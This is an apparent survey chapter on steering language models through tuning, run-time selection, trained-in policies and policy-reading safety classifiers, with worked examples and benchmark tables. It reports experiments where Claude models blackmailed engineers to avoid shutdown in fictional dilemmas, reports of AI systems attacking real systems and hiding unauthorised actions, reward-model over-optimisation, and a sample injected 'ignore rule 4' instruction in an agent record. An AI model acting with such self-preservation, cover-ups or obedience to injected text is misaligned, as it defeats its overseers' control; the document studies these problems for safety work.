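Separate thresholds require the hospital to know each patient's group and to use it in the decision, which the law sometimes restricts. The predictor also has to be calibrated within each group, as multicalibration requires. Otherwise the 7% threshold could miss patients in group B whose risk is 8%.

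## Experiments on language models steered in training or while writing

A hospital can satisfy a new fairness rule by moving the threshold it applies to risk scores, because each score is a single number. A text generator's output has no such threshold, so an operator who wants different text has to tune the generator or choose among the texts it produces. Gans analyses this choice with separate theorems, because tuning a generator changes the average quality of its text, whereas the theorems on predictors compare beliefs with the same average.

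### Tuning as a reweighting of outputs

Let π₀(z | x) be the probability that the base generator answers prompt x with text z, and let r(x, z) be the reward model's score for that text. In RLHF, engineers look for the generator π that maximises

(average of r(x, z) over the texts π writes) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The last term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π₀) over the texts π writes. It is zero when the two generators are identical and large when π often writes things the base generator would rarely write. λ sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

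The solution is an exponential reweighting of the base generator's outputs:

π_R(z | x) = π₀(z | x) · exp(r(x, z)/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging the objective for a given prompt gives λ · log Z(x) − λ · KL(π ‖ π_R), which is highest when π equals π_R. With a penalty of 0.05, a text that scores 0.1 higher than another becomes about 7.4 times as likely, relative to the other, as it was before tuning. With a penalty of 0.5, it becomes only 1.2 times as likely.

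Gans's Theorem 4 covers a fixed objective. It assumes that the reward model's score is exactly the probability that a text is acceptable, and that the operator always prefers a higher probability. Under these assumptions, the tuned generator does at least as well as the base generator at any penalty, because tuning shifts probability from worse texts to better ones. In this comparison, the base generator's first answer goes to the user without a selection step.

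### When the balance of criteria changes

Suppose a generator answers a prompt with one of three texts, each equally often. Text A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.4 for harmlessness, B scores 0.6 and 0.8, and C scores 0.7 on both. Engineers tune the generator with a reward that weights helpfulness at 0.8 and harmlessness at 0.2, so A earns 0.80, C 0.70 and B 0.64. With a penalty weight of 0.05 for departing from the original generator, the tuned generator writes A 85% of the time, C 12% and B 3%.

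The company then tightens its safety policy and changes the weights to 0.3 and 0.7. B is now the best text, at 0.74, and A is the worst, at 0.55.

| Penalty λ | Average score, old weights | Average score, new weights |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.57 |

After the weights change, the tuned generator does worse than the untuned one, and stronger tuning widens the gap. Gans's Theorem 5 compares a tuned generator with an operator who waits to learn the weights and then picks the best text the base generator can write. The operator does better on average if the old and new weights favour different texts and the penalty is small enough. Here the operator gets 0.74 and the tuned generator gets 0.57.

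This operator can see every text the generator could write, which nobody can do in practice, and so would win by 0.80 to 0.78 even if the weights had never changed. Changing the weights matters because stronger tuning then no longer closes the gap. As the penalty approaches zero, the tuned generator always writes A, which is the best choice under the old weights but scores 0.19 less than the best choice under the new ones.

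### Selecting from a limited number of samples

In practice, an operator draws a few samples and picks the best. If the base generator writes B 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of 16 samples contains B is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. An even chance requires 69 samples.

Suppose this generator writes A, B and C 1% of the time each, and otherwise writes D, a poor text that scores 0.3 on both criteria. Engineers tune it as before, with the old weights and a penalty of 0.05. These are the average scores under the new weights:

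| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| One text from the base generator | 0.31 |
| Best of 16 from the base generator | 0.44 |
| One text from the tuned generator | 0.57 |
| Best of 16 from the tuned generator | 0.71 |
| Best of all possible texts | 0.74 |

The tuned generator almost never writes D, so it beats selection from the base generator even though the engineers tuned it to the wrong weights. The operator would need about 40 samples from the base generator to match it. Tuning also made B easier to find, raising its frequency from 1% to 3.5%, because B is worse than A but much better than D under the old weights.

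Gans accepts that embedding can work better when time or computing power allows only a few samples. Gans recommends that operators who have to embed use a larger penalty, which limits the damage if the objective later changes.

### Where the preferences are stored

Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026), in *Swiss-Knife*, sort steering methods by where they store the preferences. The location determines what an operator has to do when the preferences change:

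| Where the preferences are | Examples | What a change requires |
|---|---|---|
| In the generator's weights | RLHF, DPO | New training |
| In attributes given in the prompt | SteerLM | A new prompt, within the range covered in training |
| In an external scorer | Best-of-n, ARGS | A new scorer, or new weights on several scorers |
| In a mix of models | MOD, Rewarded Soups | New proportions |

DPO, or direct preference optimization, tunes the generator on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

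With SteerLM, an operator specifies in the prompt how much of each attribute the answer should have, such as high helpfulness and low verbosity. The operator can change these values at any time, but the generator must have learned in training what the attributes mean. The same is true of ordinary written instructions and of policies given to guard models at run time.

Among the methods with an external scorer, best-of-n scores complete answers, while ARGS adds the reward to the generator's own score for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Steering during writing can stop a bad answer early, but it requires scoring unfinished answers. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* that most reward models are trained on complete responses, so their scores for partial ones can be inconsistent.

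The last approach starts with one tuned model per objective. MOD combines the models' probabilities for each next token, so all of them have to run. Rewarded Soups averages the models' weights into a single model.

The RLHF formula shows why mixing generators can work. Suppose engineers tune one generator for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, from the same base and with the same penalty. They then raise the first generator's probabilities to the power 0.3 and the second's to the power 0.7, multiply them and rescale. This gives exactly the generator they would have got by tuning on a reward that weights helpfulness at 0.3 and harmlessness at 0.7. In the example with three equally common texts and a penalty of 0.05, the mix earns an average reward of 0.72 under the new weights, with no new training and only one sample. The result is exact for whole texts, but a real system mixes one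 token at a time, which only approximates it.

Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026) apply the idea to image generators in *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives*. They note that mixing needs only one model per objective, while covering the possible weightings by training alone would take a number of models that grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

Mixing a tuned generator with its base model changes the strength of the tuning. If the model was tuned with a penalty of λ and gets a share m of the mix, with the base getting 1 − m, the result is what tuning with a penalty of λ/m would have produced. For example, a share of 0.1 turns a penalty of 0.05 into one of 0.5. *DeRaDiff* (Manujith, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) extended this technique from language models to image generators and compared the mixes with models tuned from scratch. In 15 comparisons, the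 average gap on a measure of human preference was about a quarter of the standard deviation of the scores. Raising the share above 1, which imitates stronger tuning than the model received, eventually spoiled the images. The technique lets an operator soften a preference after training, but not replace it with another.

These methods usually combine objectives as a weighted sum, which can't express every trade-off. If text C scored 0.65 for harmlessness instead of 0.7, neither A nor B would beat it on both criteria, yet no pair of weights would give it the highest weighted sum. A policy layer could still choose it with a different rule, such as "the most helpful text with a harmlessness of at least 0.6".

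*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same limitation by adjusting how much weight each objective gets during training. In one maths experiment that prioritised accuracy, the method raised accuracy from 83.2% to 85.0% and shortened the average solution from 701 to 619 tokens. When all objectives had equal weight, accuracy fell slightly. The operator still needs a new training run to change the priorities.

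### Swiss-Knife

Karmakar and colleagues built Swiss-Knife for operators whose objectives change faster than they can retrain. A small language model proposes seven next steps for an answer, and three scorers rate each one for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness respectively. Each scorer is a small set of additional weights for a larger, frozen model. Its rating is based on how much adding these weights raises the step's probability.

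The system combines the ratings using weights that the operator can change, then runs a five-round tournament between pairs of candidates. Less certain ratings have less effect on the result of a match. The system then samples a winner, favouring candidates with good ratings and tournament results, and moves on to the next step.

Karmakar and colleagues tested seven weightings of the three objectives on 120 prompts, with another language model as the judge. They averaged quality, safety and honesty with a harmonic mean (F1), which is low if any of the three is low.

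| Method | Quality | Safety | Honesty | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss-Knife | 0.800 | 0.964 | 0.677 | 0.797 |
| No steering | 0.696 | 0.975 | 0.651 | 0.750 |
| Best-of-n | 0.674 | 0.977 | 0.651 | 0.742 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.650 | 0.964 | 0.602 | 0.708 |
| ARGS | 0.607 | 0.972 | 0.586 | 0.685 |
| MOD | 0.348 | 0.991 | 0.410 | 0.474 |

The frozen model with no steering was the strongest competitor, scoring 0.750. Each of the four established methods made the balance worse. MOD had the highest safety score but refused two-thirds of the prompts.

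The comparison didn't include a model tuned with RLHF on all three objectives. The closest was Rewarded Soups with all the weight on one objective, which is a model tuned only for that objective. The three models of this kind had F1 scores of 0.688 for helpfulness, 0.720 for honesty and 0.543 for harmlessness. Swiss-Knife scored between 0.780 and 0.800 with the same weights. A model tuned for one objective does badly on a balanced measure, so these results are weak evidence against embedding a well-chosen balance in a model.

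Replacing a scorer took 0.05 milliseconds, and changing the weights took no measurable time. But the new weights barely changed the answers. The correlation between an objective's weight and its score was only 0.21, which was not statistically significant with so few weightings. With all the weight on honesty, Swiss-Knife scored 0.649 for honesty, less than the 0.694 it reached with two mixed weightings. Swiss-Knife made the answers better overall, but the experiment doesn't show that an operator can get a chosen trade-off by setting the weights.

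Swiss-Knife is also slow. With seven candidates and three scorers, every step needs 21 ratings. It wrote 2.13 tokens per second, compared with 24.5 for the frozen model, so a 300-token answer would take about 140 seconds instead of 12. With one scorer, it wrote 4.83 tokens per second.

### Why the scale of each reward matters

Training a reward model on comparisons doesn't determine the scale of its scores. Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves every ranking the same, but it gives the model ten times as much influence in a weighted sum.

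In Swiss-Knife, the typical spread of scores among the seven candidates was 0.0050 for harmlessness, 0.0035 for helpfulness and 0.0008 for honesty. Without normalisation, equal weights would give the honesty scorer only about 9% of the influence and the harmlessness scorer 52%. Swiss-Knife therefore subtracts each scorer's average over the seven candidates and divides by its spread. When Karmakar and colleagues switched normalisation off, F1 fell from 0.741 to 0.524 on half the prompts. Honesty fell most and safety hardly changed, as the spreads would suggest. But they switched it off throughout the system, so part of the drop comes from tournament results heavily outweighing the ratings.

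Normalising within a small group of candidates magnifies trivial differences when all seven are almost equally harmless, because it divides by the spread. One also cannot tell from the normalised scores whether all seven are harmful. Karmakar and colleagues suggest applying a separate harmfulness threshold before the final choice. Part of the decision would then again use the score-and-threshold design, which depends on a score with a fixed meaning.

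### Over-optimising the reward model

A reward model only approximates what people want, and optimising against it exploits its mistakes. Karmakar and colleagues cite Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), who found that the reward model's score and the true reward diverge as optimisation increases. Gans describes the mechanism by treating the learned reward as a weighted average of true quality and a spurious feature, such as a confident tone.

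Suppose the base generator writes a careful answer 90% of the time and an overconfident one 10% of the time. The careful answer has an 80% chance of being acceptable and the overconfident one 50%. The reward model was trained on the judgments of people who liked confidence, so it scores the careful answer 0.70 and the overconfident one 0.75. Before tuning, 77% of answers are acceptable. Tuning lowers this to 73% with a penalty of 0.05 and to 52% with a penalty of 0.01.

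Separating the reward model from the generator doesn't prevent overconfident answers. With the same reward model, best-of-16 sampling selects the overconfident answer whenever it appears among the samples, which happens 81% of the time, and only 56% of the selected answers are acceptable. Separation only makes the problem easier to fix, because the operator can replace the reward model without retraining the generator.

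The operator can also make selection less sensitive to small errors in the scores. If the operator always chooses the highest-scoring candidate, a tiny bias can decide between candidates with close scores. Karmakar and colleagues proved that their pairwise comparisons, followed by a random draw that favours the better candidates, limit how much such a bias can change a candidate's chance of selection. On 125 harmlessness prompts, their method had a judged toxicity of 0.047, compared with 0.089 for a tournament in which the higher score always won.

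The individual uncertainty estimates were of little use. Shuffling them among the candidates did no harm, but setting them all to zero made the results slightly worse. The benefit probably came from making every match less decisive, since the system couldn't identify which scores were wrong.

### Combining tuning and steering

Shen and colleagues tested tuning and steering separately and together. For tuning, they gave the generator a shared body and a separate output layer for each objective. An operator can still change the mix of output layers after tuning, while the model runs. Two output layers took about 13% more time and 7% more memory than one. For steering, the generator proposed several next steps and a process reward model, which scores partial answers, picked one.

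The table gives the scores for each objective when the output layers had equal weight and the scorer targeted that objective. The maths results are from a model with 7 billion parameters, and the others are from one with 8 billion.

| Objective | Neither | Tuning | Steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths accuracy | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Maths engagement | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
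| Helpfulness | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Honesty | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Truthfulness | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

The two methods complement each other most clearly in maths. Steering the untuned generator for accuracy got 80% of the answers right but left engagement (how well the explanation holds a student's interest) at 0.46. Steering the tuned generator the same way gave the same accuracy with engagement at 0.86. Tuning had made engaging explanations common enough that selecting for accuracy no longer meant giving them up. Likewise, in the example with texts A to D, the best achievable result comes from selecting among the tuned generator's texts.

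Shen and colleagues found that steering improved maths accuracy more than tuning did, while tuning did more for engagement in maths. These results support their conclusion that steering helps most when a computer can check the answer and tuning helps most with subjective qualities. But steering alone also beat tuning alone on helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness, none of which a computer can check. Reward models both steered and graded those answers, so part of the gain may be over-optimisation.

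The experiment also shows how much the method of embedding matters when objectives conflict. On examples where helpfulness and honesty favoured different answers, when Shen and colleagues pooled all the preferences and tuned a single output layer, helpfulness fell from 0.58 to 0.34 and honesty from 0.30 to 0.07. With separate output layers at equal weight, the scores were 0.61 and 0.35. MODPO, which combines weighted objectives in training, scored 0.61 and 0.34. The drops therefore came from pooling contradictory examples, and a model can embed more than one objective without them.

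Steering slowed generation here too. With five candidates per step, generation took 39 seconds when the process reward model selected among them and about 10 seconds when the selection was random.

### Policies trained into the model

A scorer may miss a problem its designers never thought of. But training can, in principle, give the model reasons that it applies in new situations. The best evidence for this comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

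Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent learns that engineers will shut it down and finds that it could blackmail one of them. Across three such tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Kutasov and colleagues first tuned it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well:

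| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same kind of data, scaled up | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples of good behaviour helped much less than examples that also explained it. The most surprising result is in the last row, where the data consisted of conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. This data worked as well as a dataset 28 times its size that closely resembled the tests.

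Training on advice also carried over better to other situations, producing the best overall result in a broader automated audit. Training on near-copies of the tests lowered the test scores without reducing misbehaviour in that audit. An operator who trains a rule into a model and checks it with similar cases could therefore believe the model has learned the rule when it has learned only how to handle those cases.

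The results depended on the quality of the explanations. Claude drafted the advice, then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewrite, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

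These results weaken the argument that embedding a policy always makes a system rigid. A set of 3 million tokens is small for language-model training, so a developer could perhaps revise it quickly. But Kutasov and colleagues trained the models toward a fixed set of principles. They didn't change a principle afterwards and measure whether the model followed the new one and stopped applying the old one in every situation it had spread to.

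Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) come closer to such a test in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained models on documents discussing a written specification of the model's behaviour, then trained them all on the same examples of good behaviour. Two models could still adopt different values, depending on which specification their documents discussed. A developer can therefore change what a model learns from existing examples by changing the documents. But the training on documents has to come before the final tuning, so every revision means repeating both stages.

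OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from a similar experiment. Documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason through problems. On realistic tests of chat and agents, documents about well-behaved AI led to about the same scores as documents about misaligned AI. The models, documents and later training all differed from Anthropic's, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that whether a policy survives depends on the training that follows.

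By December 2026, Anthropic's researchers were also more cautious. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. A model that does well in fictional dilemmas evidently won't always behave well elsewhere.

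An external policy layer may catch some of these failures, but Lindsey says newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. A scorer that reads only the text would then have less evidence of what the model is about to do, so Lindsey's team is developing monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

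## Tests of safety classifiers that read the policy at run time

An external layer can only catch what someone has defined as a problem. If the layer is a guard that reads a written policy, a company can change that definition by editing the policy, but only if the guard's verdicts depend on the text. A guard trained on thousands of phishing emails labelled "unsafe" may keep flagging them under a policy that permits them, such as one for a security team's archive.

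### From written policy to verdict

The guard receives a policy, usually a numbered list of rules, and the content to judge, which may be a prompt, an answer, an image or a record of an agent's actions. It returns a verdict, often with the number of the violated rule so that a reviewer can check the decision.

*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard for agents. The policy goes into the system instruction, and the record of the agent's actions goes into a separate field that the guard should treat only as evidence. An instruction hidden in the record, such as "ignore rule 4", should therefore have no effect. The guard writes a short analysis and then lists every violated rule, or gives the code NR if there is none.

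Suppose a company forbids its agents to keep customer records for more than 90 days, then cuts the limit to 30. The correct verdicts are:

| Agent's action | 90-day limit | 30-day limit |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps records for 14 days | Compliant | Compliant |
| Keeps records for 60 days | Compliant | Violation |
| Keeps records for 120 days | Violation | Violation |

Only the 60-day verdict should change. The 14-day case is just as important to test, because a guard that flagged every action involving stored records after the edit would also get the 60-day case right.

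Guards differ in how much they write before the verdict. Shieldstral, a small guard from Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, answers a single yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes violence. If z_yes and z_no are the model's raw scores for the two words, the guard's score is

s = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no)),

and the default cutoff is 0.5. An operator can change the question, the cutoff or both, which combines a policy-reading guard with the score-and-threshold design. To set the cutoff from the costs of errors, the operator would first have to check that the scores are calibrated.

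Other guards, such as the gpt-oss-safeguard models that OpenAI released in October 2025, write out how the policy applies before they label the content. *SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard with three modes. The slow mode checks the rules one by one, and the fast mode gives the verdict immediately. The hybrid mode starts with "safe" or "unsafe" and continues to the reasoning only if the model's confidence in that first word is low.

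### Training on the same content under different policies

Ordinary safety data lets a classifier ignore the policy in its input. If every training example about weapons is labeled "unsafe", the classifier can get those labels right by learning to flag weapons. Developers of classifiers that read the policy therefore pair the same content with different policies, so that the content alone doesn't determine the label.

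Feng and colleagues built 10,939 training examples with policies of 1 to 100 rules. In some, they left the record of an agent's actions unchanged and edited the policy, for example by adding an exception or changing a limit. In others, they left the policy unchanged and edited the record so that the agent refused a request instead of carrying it out. They also reordered and renumbered rules, which should leave the verdict unchanged in substance. Small details can change the verdict, since a failed attempt to delete a file breaks a rule against attempting deletion but not a rule against completing it.

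After this supervised stage, reinforcement learning rewards the guard for a complete list of violations. An exact list receives a reward of 1. If the agent broke rules 2 and 5, the guard receives about 0.33 for listing only rule 2 and −0.5 for reporting no violation. A simple right-or-wrong reward for detecting a violation would score the incomplete list as highly as the exact one.

Bai and colleagues edited rules by widening or narrowing them, adding exemptions or requiring evidence of intent, then relabelled the same content under the edited rules. They also invented rules outside the guard's usual categories, such as limits on legal or health advice, and presented the same policy as full text, a summary or a list of titles. When reasoning, a model that began with "unsafe" tended to spend the rest of its answer justifying that word, so they left the first word out of the reinforcement-learning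 update to let the model learn to overturn it.

For Shieldstral, Calvi and colleagues paired the same text with different questions. For example, a text that urges someone to burn down a house while people sleep gets a "yes" when the question is about physical violence and a "no" when it is about a related type of harm. They measured F1, which is high only if a classifier catches most violations and most of what it flags is a violation. On categories they designed separately from the training categories, the untrained model flagged nothing. Training on public safety data raised F1 to 61%, and adding generated examples with varied questions raised it to 84%.

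The clearest evidence that paired policies help comes from image moderation. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, trained a guard on pairs in which one policy blocks an image and another permits it. For each pair, they added the penalty

max(0, m − (s_block − s_permit)),

where s_block and s_permit are the guard's "unsafe" scores for the image under the two policies. The penalty disappears once the blocking policy produces a score at least m higher than the permitting one. In their larger model, training on the same examples without this penalty gave an F1 of 59%, compared with 77% with it. It was even worse than skipping the second stage of training altogether, which gave 73%. The gain therefore came from the direct comparison between the two policies, since the extra examples alone did harm.

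### Accuracy when the policy stays the same

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which each model received several policies at once, and an item counted as correct only if the model's labels were right under all of them.

| Model | Items right under every policy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal guard) | 52.2% |
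| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% |

OpenAI trained the two open guards from the general models in the last two rows. Training these models to apply supplied policies raised their scores by 12 to 14 percentage points, enough for the 20b guard to match gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general model.

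A guard that scores 46% can still get most individual decisions right. If errors were independent, that score would mean about 86% accuracy per policy with five policies per item, or 93% with ten. OpenAI does not give that number. The strict measure is still the relevant one for a company that enforces all its rules at once, since a single wrong label can block a legitimate post or let a forbidden one through.

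The models' scores were much closer on public data sets. On a moderation set that OpenAI released in 2022, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b had an F1 of 82.9%, compared with 80.4% for the general model it came from. On ToxicChat, a set of real questions to a chatbot, the scores were 79.3% and 76.7%.

OpenAI also acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, though it does not report by how much. It suggests considering a dedicated classifier for more complex risks. The higher accuracy is a practical reason to train a policy into the classifier if the policy rarely changes, especially since reading a policy at run time also takes time and computing power. A company that expects frequent revisions to a rule must weigh that accuracy against collecting new labels for each revision.

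A guard's accuracy also depends on who wrote the test. Feng and colleagues evaluated several guards on their own test set, AdaptiveSafety, and on DynaBench, from the developers of DynaGuard, an earlier policy-reading guard. About half the cases in each set are violations, so a guard that always gave the same verdict would score about 50%.

| Model | AdaptiveSafety | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard-8B | 89.5% | 76.8% |
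| DynaGuard-8B | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 58.9% | 51.9% |

AdaGuard and DynaGuard each outperform the other on the test made by their own developers, and DynaGuard is only modestly better than chance on AdaGuard's test. GPT-5.2, a general model not specially trained as a guard, beats both on DynaBench, the test from DynaGuard's developers. A company with an unusual policy therefore can't assume that a guard's published accuracy will hold for that policy.

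Qwen3Guard, which was built around a fixed set of harm categories, serves as a control. It received the same policies as the others but caught only 2% of the violations in DynaBench, which suggests that putting a policy in the input does little for a guard that wasn't trained to use one.

AdaGuard-8B had an accuracy of 88% on AdaptiveSafety even when policies contained 51 to 100 rules. Identifying exactly which rules were violated was harder. AdaGuard-8B did this correctly in 77% of all cases, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2.

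### Deleting the violated rule

A safety classifier can be accurate without following the policy it is given. If it flags phishing regardless of the policy, its verdicts on phishing will be right for as long as the policy forbids it. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested whether classifiers followed the policy by taking content that violated it and deleting only the violated rule, so that the correct verdict became "safe".

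Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, the only specialised guard in the test, changed its verdict in 36%.

The correct answer after the deletion is always "safe", so the test favours a model that tends to answer "safe" anyway. Qwen3-4B without reasoning did miss many violations under the full policy, with an F1 of only 27%. But Qwen3-4B with reasoning and DynaGuard had nearly the same F1, 55% and 57%, so a tendency to answer "safe" is a less convincing explanation for the gap between 82% and 36%.

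When Li and colleagues removed the whole policy, all three models classified almost everything as safe. DynaGuard's verdicts therefore depended on whether it had a policy, but it often flagged the content when given any list of rules, even one without the relevant rule.

Reordering the rules, which should make no difference, lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 82% to 74%. Qwen3-4B with reasoning stayed at about 77% accuracy, although some of its verdicts changed with the order. Li and colleagues conclude that training DynaGuard on policies eroded its ability to reason about them. That goes further than their evidence, because they compared DynaGuard with a model half its size rather than with the model it was trained from. The results do show that specialised training can leave a guard more accurate under the original policy but less responsive when that policy is edited.

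### Changes of meaning and changes of wording

When a company revises a policy, it usually rewords some sentences without intending to change what they mean. A guard's verdicts should respond to changes in meaning but not to changes in wording alone. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) call this property *policy invariance* in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* They tested general language models as safety judges, without special training as guards. Each judge received a policy and a record of an agent's actions, and answered "safe" or "unsafe".

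To change a policy's meaning, Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks. The strict version might forbid "any violation" and the lenient one only "clear and significant violations". To change only the wording, they restructured sentences, swapped words for others of equal force, or moved exceptions from the individual rules to a section at the start. Three annotators had to agree that each rewording preserved the meaning on six points, including the scope of the rule and its exceptions.

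Judges sometimes change their verdict when given the same prompt twice. Weng and colleagues measured the rate of these changes and subtracted it from the effect of each rewording. In the table, the first column of figures gives all changed verdicts, and the next three give only the changes beyond that rate.

| Judge | Strict to lenient | Sentences restructured | Words swapped | Exceptions moved | Chance rate |
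|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 35.0% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.0% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | 6.3% |

Of the 516 verdicts that changed under the lenient policy, 515 changed from "unsafe" to "safe", so the judges clearly responded to the policy's meaning. It is less certain that they changed the right number of verdicts. In the main sample from this data set, human annotators had given half the cases different labels under strict and lenient standards. If the cases in this test had the same mix, a judge that agreed with the annotators would have changed about half its verdicts. DeepSeek changed many more than that, and Claude Haiku changed many fewer.

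Moving the exceptions changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond chance. Weng and colleagues give this as their maximum, although restructuring sentences changed 10.4% of Gemini's verdicts. For every judge, switching to the lenient policy changed at least three times as many verdicts as any rewording did, so their numbers don't support their conclusion that the judges react to meaningful and meaningless edits "with comparable strength". Still, if a company relaxes one rule and tidies up the document at the same time, it can't easily tell which new verdicts come from the new rule.

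Rewording the policy changed the verdicts of GPT-5.6-sol, the only large model in the test, no more often than repeating the test with the same wording. Sensitivity to wording may therefore be a weakness of the small, cheap models that companies prefer for moderation, though one large model is too few to establish a trend. GPT-5.6-sol still gave different verdicts in about 6% of comparisons between identical runs, so some of its verdicts would change after a policy revision for reasons unrelated to the revision.

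The results also varied with the policy. Of the four small judges, GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive to rewording under the first policy but the most sensitive under a second.

### One image under several policies

Song and colleagues' PolicyShiftBench test changes the policy while keeping the image the same. It pairs each of 265 images with between seven and eight policies on average. For example, a policy for medical education might permit nudity in a medical context, while a policy for a family platform blocks it everywhere.

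They report the usual F1 and a stricter *policy shift score*, which gives credit only if the guard judges the same image correctly under two policies that require opposite verdicts.

| Model | F1 | Policy shift score |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B (specialised guard) | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20.6 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49.4 | 27.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
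| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner-VL-3B has a higher F1 than GPT-5.4, but it gets almost no pairs right. If half the correct verdicts are "block", a guard that blocks everything has an F1 of 67% and a policy shift score of zero. Random guessing would get both verdicts right in a quarter of pairs, so GuardReasoner-VL-3B's score of 3.2 suggests that it gave nearly every image the same verdict under both policies.

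Training raised the policy shift score from 4.8 for the base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to 72.1 for PolicyShiftGuard-7B. The score was nearly as high, at 70.4, on 12 policies that Song and colleagues kept out of training. Accuracy on those policies was only 70%, compared with 86% on familiar ones, and Gemini-3-Flash did better at 78%. After training, the guard took the policy into account, but it was less reliable at applying unfamiliar policies.

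Reasoning before the verdict helped general models here, as it did in the deletion test. It raised the policy shift score of Qwen3.5-35B, a mid-sized model, from 19 to 30. But PolicyShiftGuard versions trained to reason had a lower F1 than versions trained to give only the verdict (65% against 77% for the larger model). Reasoning seems to make up for a lack of practice with changing policies, and it may add little once a guard has had that practice.

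### Adding a restriction and lifting one

A classifier can fail in different ways when a policy is tightened and when it is relaxed. Bai and colleagues tested both kinds of change, with 500 examples of each of four situations. Every policy also included rules that didn't apply to the content. The table compares SingGuard in its slow mode with Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model.

| Change to the policy | Correct verdict | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard |
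|---|---|---|---|
| New rule forbids content that used to be safe | Unsafe | 38.0% | 57.0% |
| New rule replaces the old rule against the content | Unsafe | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| The rule against the content is gone | Safe | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| No rule ever applied | Safe | 94.4% | 91.6% |

SingGuard is much better than the general model at enforcing a new restriction, but it still misses 43% of the content that a new rule forbids. It is no better than the general model when a company lifts a rule, and would still block more than a quarter of the content that the company now permits.

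SingGuard's accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points where the correct verdict was "unsafe" and fell by only 2 where it was "safe", so flagging more content overall explains little of the gain. The training taught it to apply new rules but did less to stop it applying old ones that were no longer in the policy. An operator might not notice this, since users rarely see the harmless material that a filter has blocked.

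### Editing the rules of a frozen guard

In *Jev-Guard*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) edited the rules given to Jev-Guard, a trained classifier with 2 billion parameters, without changing the model. The classifier first selects the relevant policy from a tree of 73, then labels the case "compliant" or "violation" and, separately, "safe" or "unsafe". On 7,033 ordinary cases, the safe/unsafe label was correct 94% of the time.

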